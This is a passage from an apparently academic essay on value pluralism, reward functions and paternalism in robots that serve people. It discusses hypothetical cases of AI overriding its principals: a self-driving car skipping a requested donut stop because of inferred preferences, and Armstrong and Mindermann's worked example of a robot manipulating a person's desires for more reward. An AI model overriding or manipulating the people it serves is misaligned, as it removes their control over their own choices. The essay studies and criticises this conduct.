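Part of the dispute is whether all values fit on one scale. Value monists think they do, while pluralists think several things, such as love, knowledge and justice, are good in themselves and can't be measured on a common scale. A reward function reflects the monist view, because it gives every outcome a single number.

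Suppose an elderly man can't decide whether he would rather have a care robot watch him at night or risk falling with nobody to find him. A reward function can represent this as a tie, but then any small improvement to one option, such as lowering the camera's resolution slightly to give him more privacy, should settle the matter. If he still can't decide, he neither prefers one option nor values them equally. The Boltzmann model would treat his hesitation as noise.

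Defenders of reward functions can reply that the robot must either watch him tonight or not. Either choice implies a trade-off between privacy and safety, so it is better to make that trade-off explicit and learn it from him. This is a good reason to use a reward function for making decisions, but it doesn't show that the number describes what he values or that the robot should decide. The robot could explain the choice and let him make it, allowing for a different choice next month.

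The objection also matters more for some tasks than for others. When a robot carries a cup across a desk, a weighted sum of distances probably captures nearly everything the owner cares about. Such a sum is much less likely to be enough when a robot looks after someone, because dignity or fairness may be at stake and people disagree about what these require.

### Instructions, intentions and interests

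A robot may not be entitled to act on what somebody wants, even when it has inferred this correctly. For example, an owner might tell the robot to bring the coffee straight over. Taken literally, the instruction would have the robot carry the cup over their laptop, but the owner intends to have coffee soon and a working laptop. If the robot has inferred that the owner sleeps badly, it may be in their interest not to have coffee at all.

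Horter and colleagues studied the first of these gaps in an earlier paper, *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?* (2026). They later summarised their finding: in some circumstances, people prefer a machine to follow the intention behind their words, which implies that in others they want it to do as they said. A robot that is unsure can also ask. *Distill* (2026) presents an interface that helps people clarify what they meant by an instruction to a robot, and its user study found the interface effective at drawing out their intentions.

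The charge of paternalism applies when a machine goes beyond a person's intentions and acts on their interests. Suppose somebody asks a self-driving car to stop for donuts, but the car has calculated, as Evans and colleagues' algorithm did, a probability of 0.59 that they actually prefer the café. If the right choice is worth 2 more than the wrong one, going to the café has an expected advantage of 0.59 × 2 − 0.41 × 2 = 0.36, so a car that only maximises the inferred reward would drive past the donut shop.

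One way to avoid this is to count being overruled as something people dislike. If being overruled is worse than −0.36 for the passenger, the car should stop for donuts. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) measure people's sense of control in its own right. They asked people to rate how much in control they would feel with household robots at four levels of autonomy, and to rank the levels for tasks with different risks. But the designer must still include the dislike of being overruled as a feature, and a robot that attributes its owner's complaints to bias would learn the wrong weight for it.

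Armstrong and Mindermann show that the goal of maximizing a person's reward can itself lead a robot to override them. If the person is less than fully rational, a robot that knows their reward function could always earn more reward by taking over their decisions. The robot might also gain by changing what they want. Suppose that serving someone's present wishes is worth 10. Talking them into a craving that is very easy to satisfy would be worth 100 if the craving counts as what they really want and 9.5 if it doesn't. With only a 1% chance that it counts, the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4. This is more than 10, so the robot manipulates them. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their formalism has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination that would forbid this.

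Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in their method, which uses a language model to select which human choices to distrust. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where decades of experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence works well for the question about Linda the bank teller, because most people see the mistake once somebody explains it, but less well for choices about risk or delay, where even careful people disagree about what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which Slovic and Tversky gave participants a famous puzzle about gambles. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

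If a robot suspects that a person is mistaken about a fact, such as the chance of a spill, it can tell them and see whether they change their mind. If they do, their earlier choice was a mistake by their own standards. If they hear the facts and still make the same choice, the robot has much weaker grounds for calling it a bias. This test isn't perfect, because people can be talked into things and the robot chooses what to tell them. But it leaves the decision with the person, who can also tell the robot that it has misunderstood.
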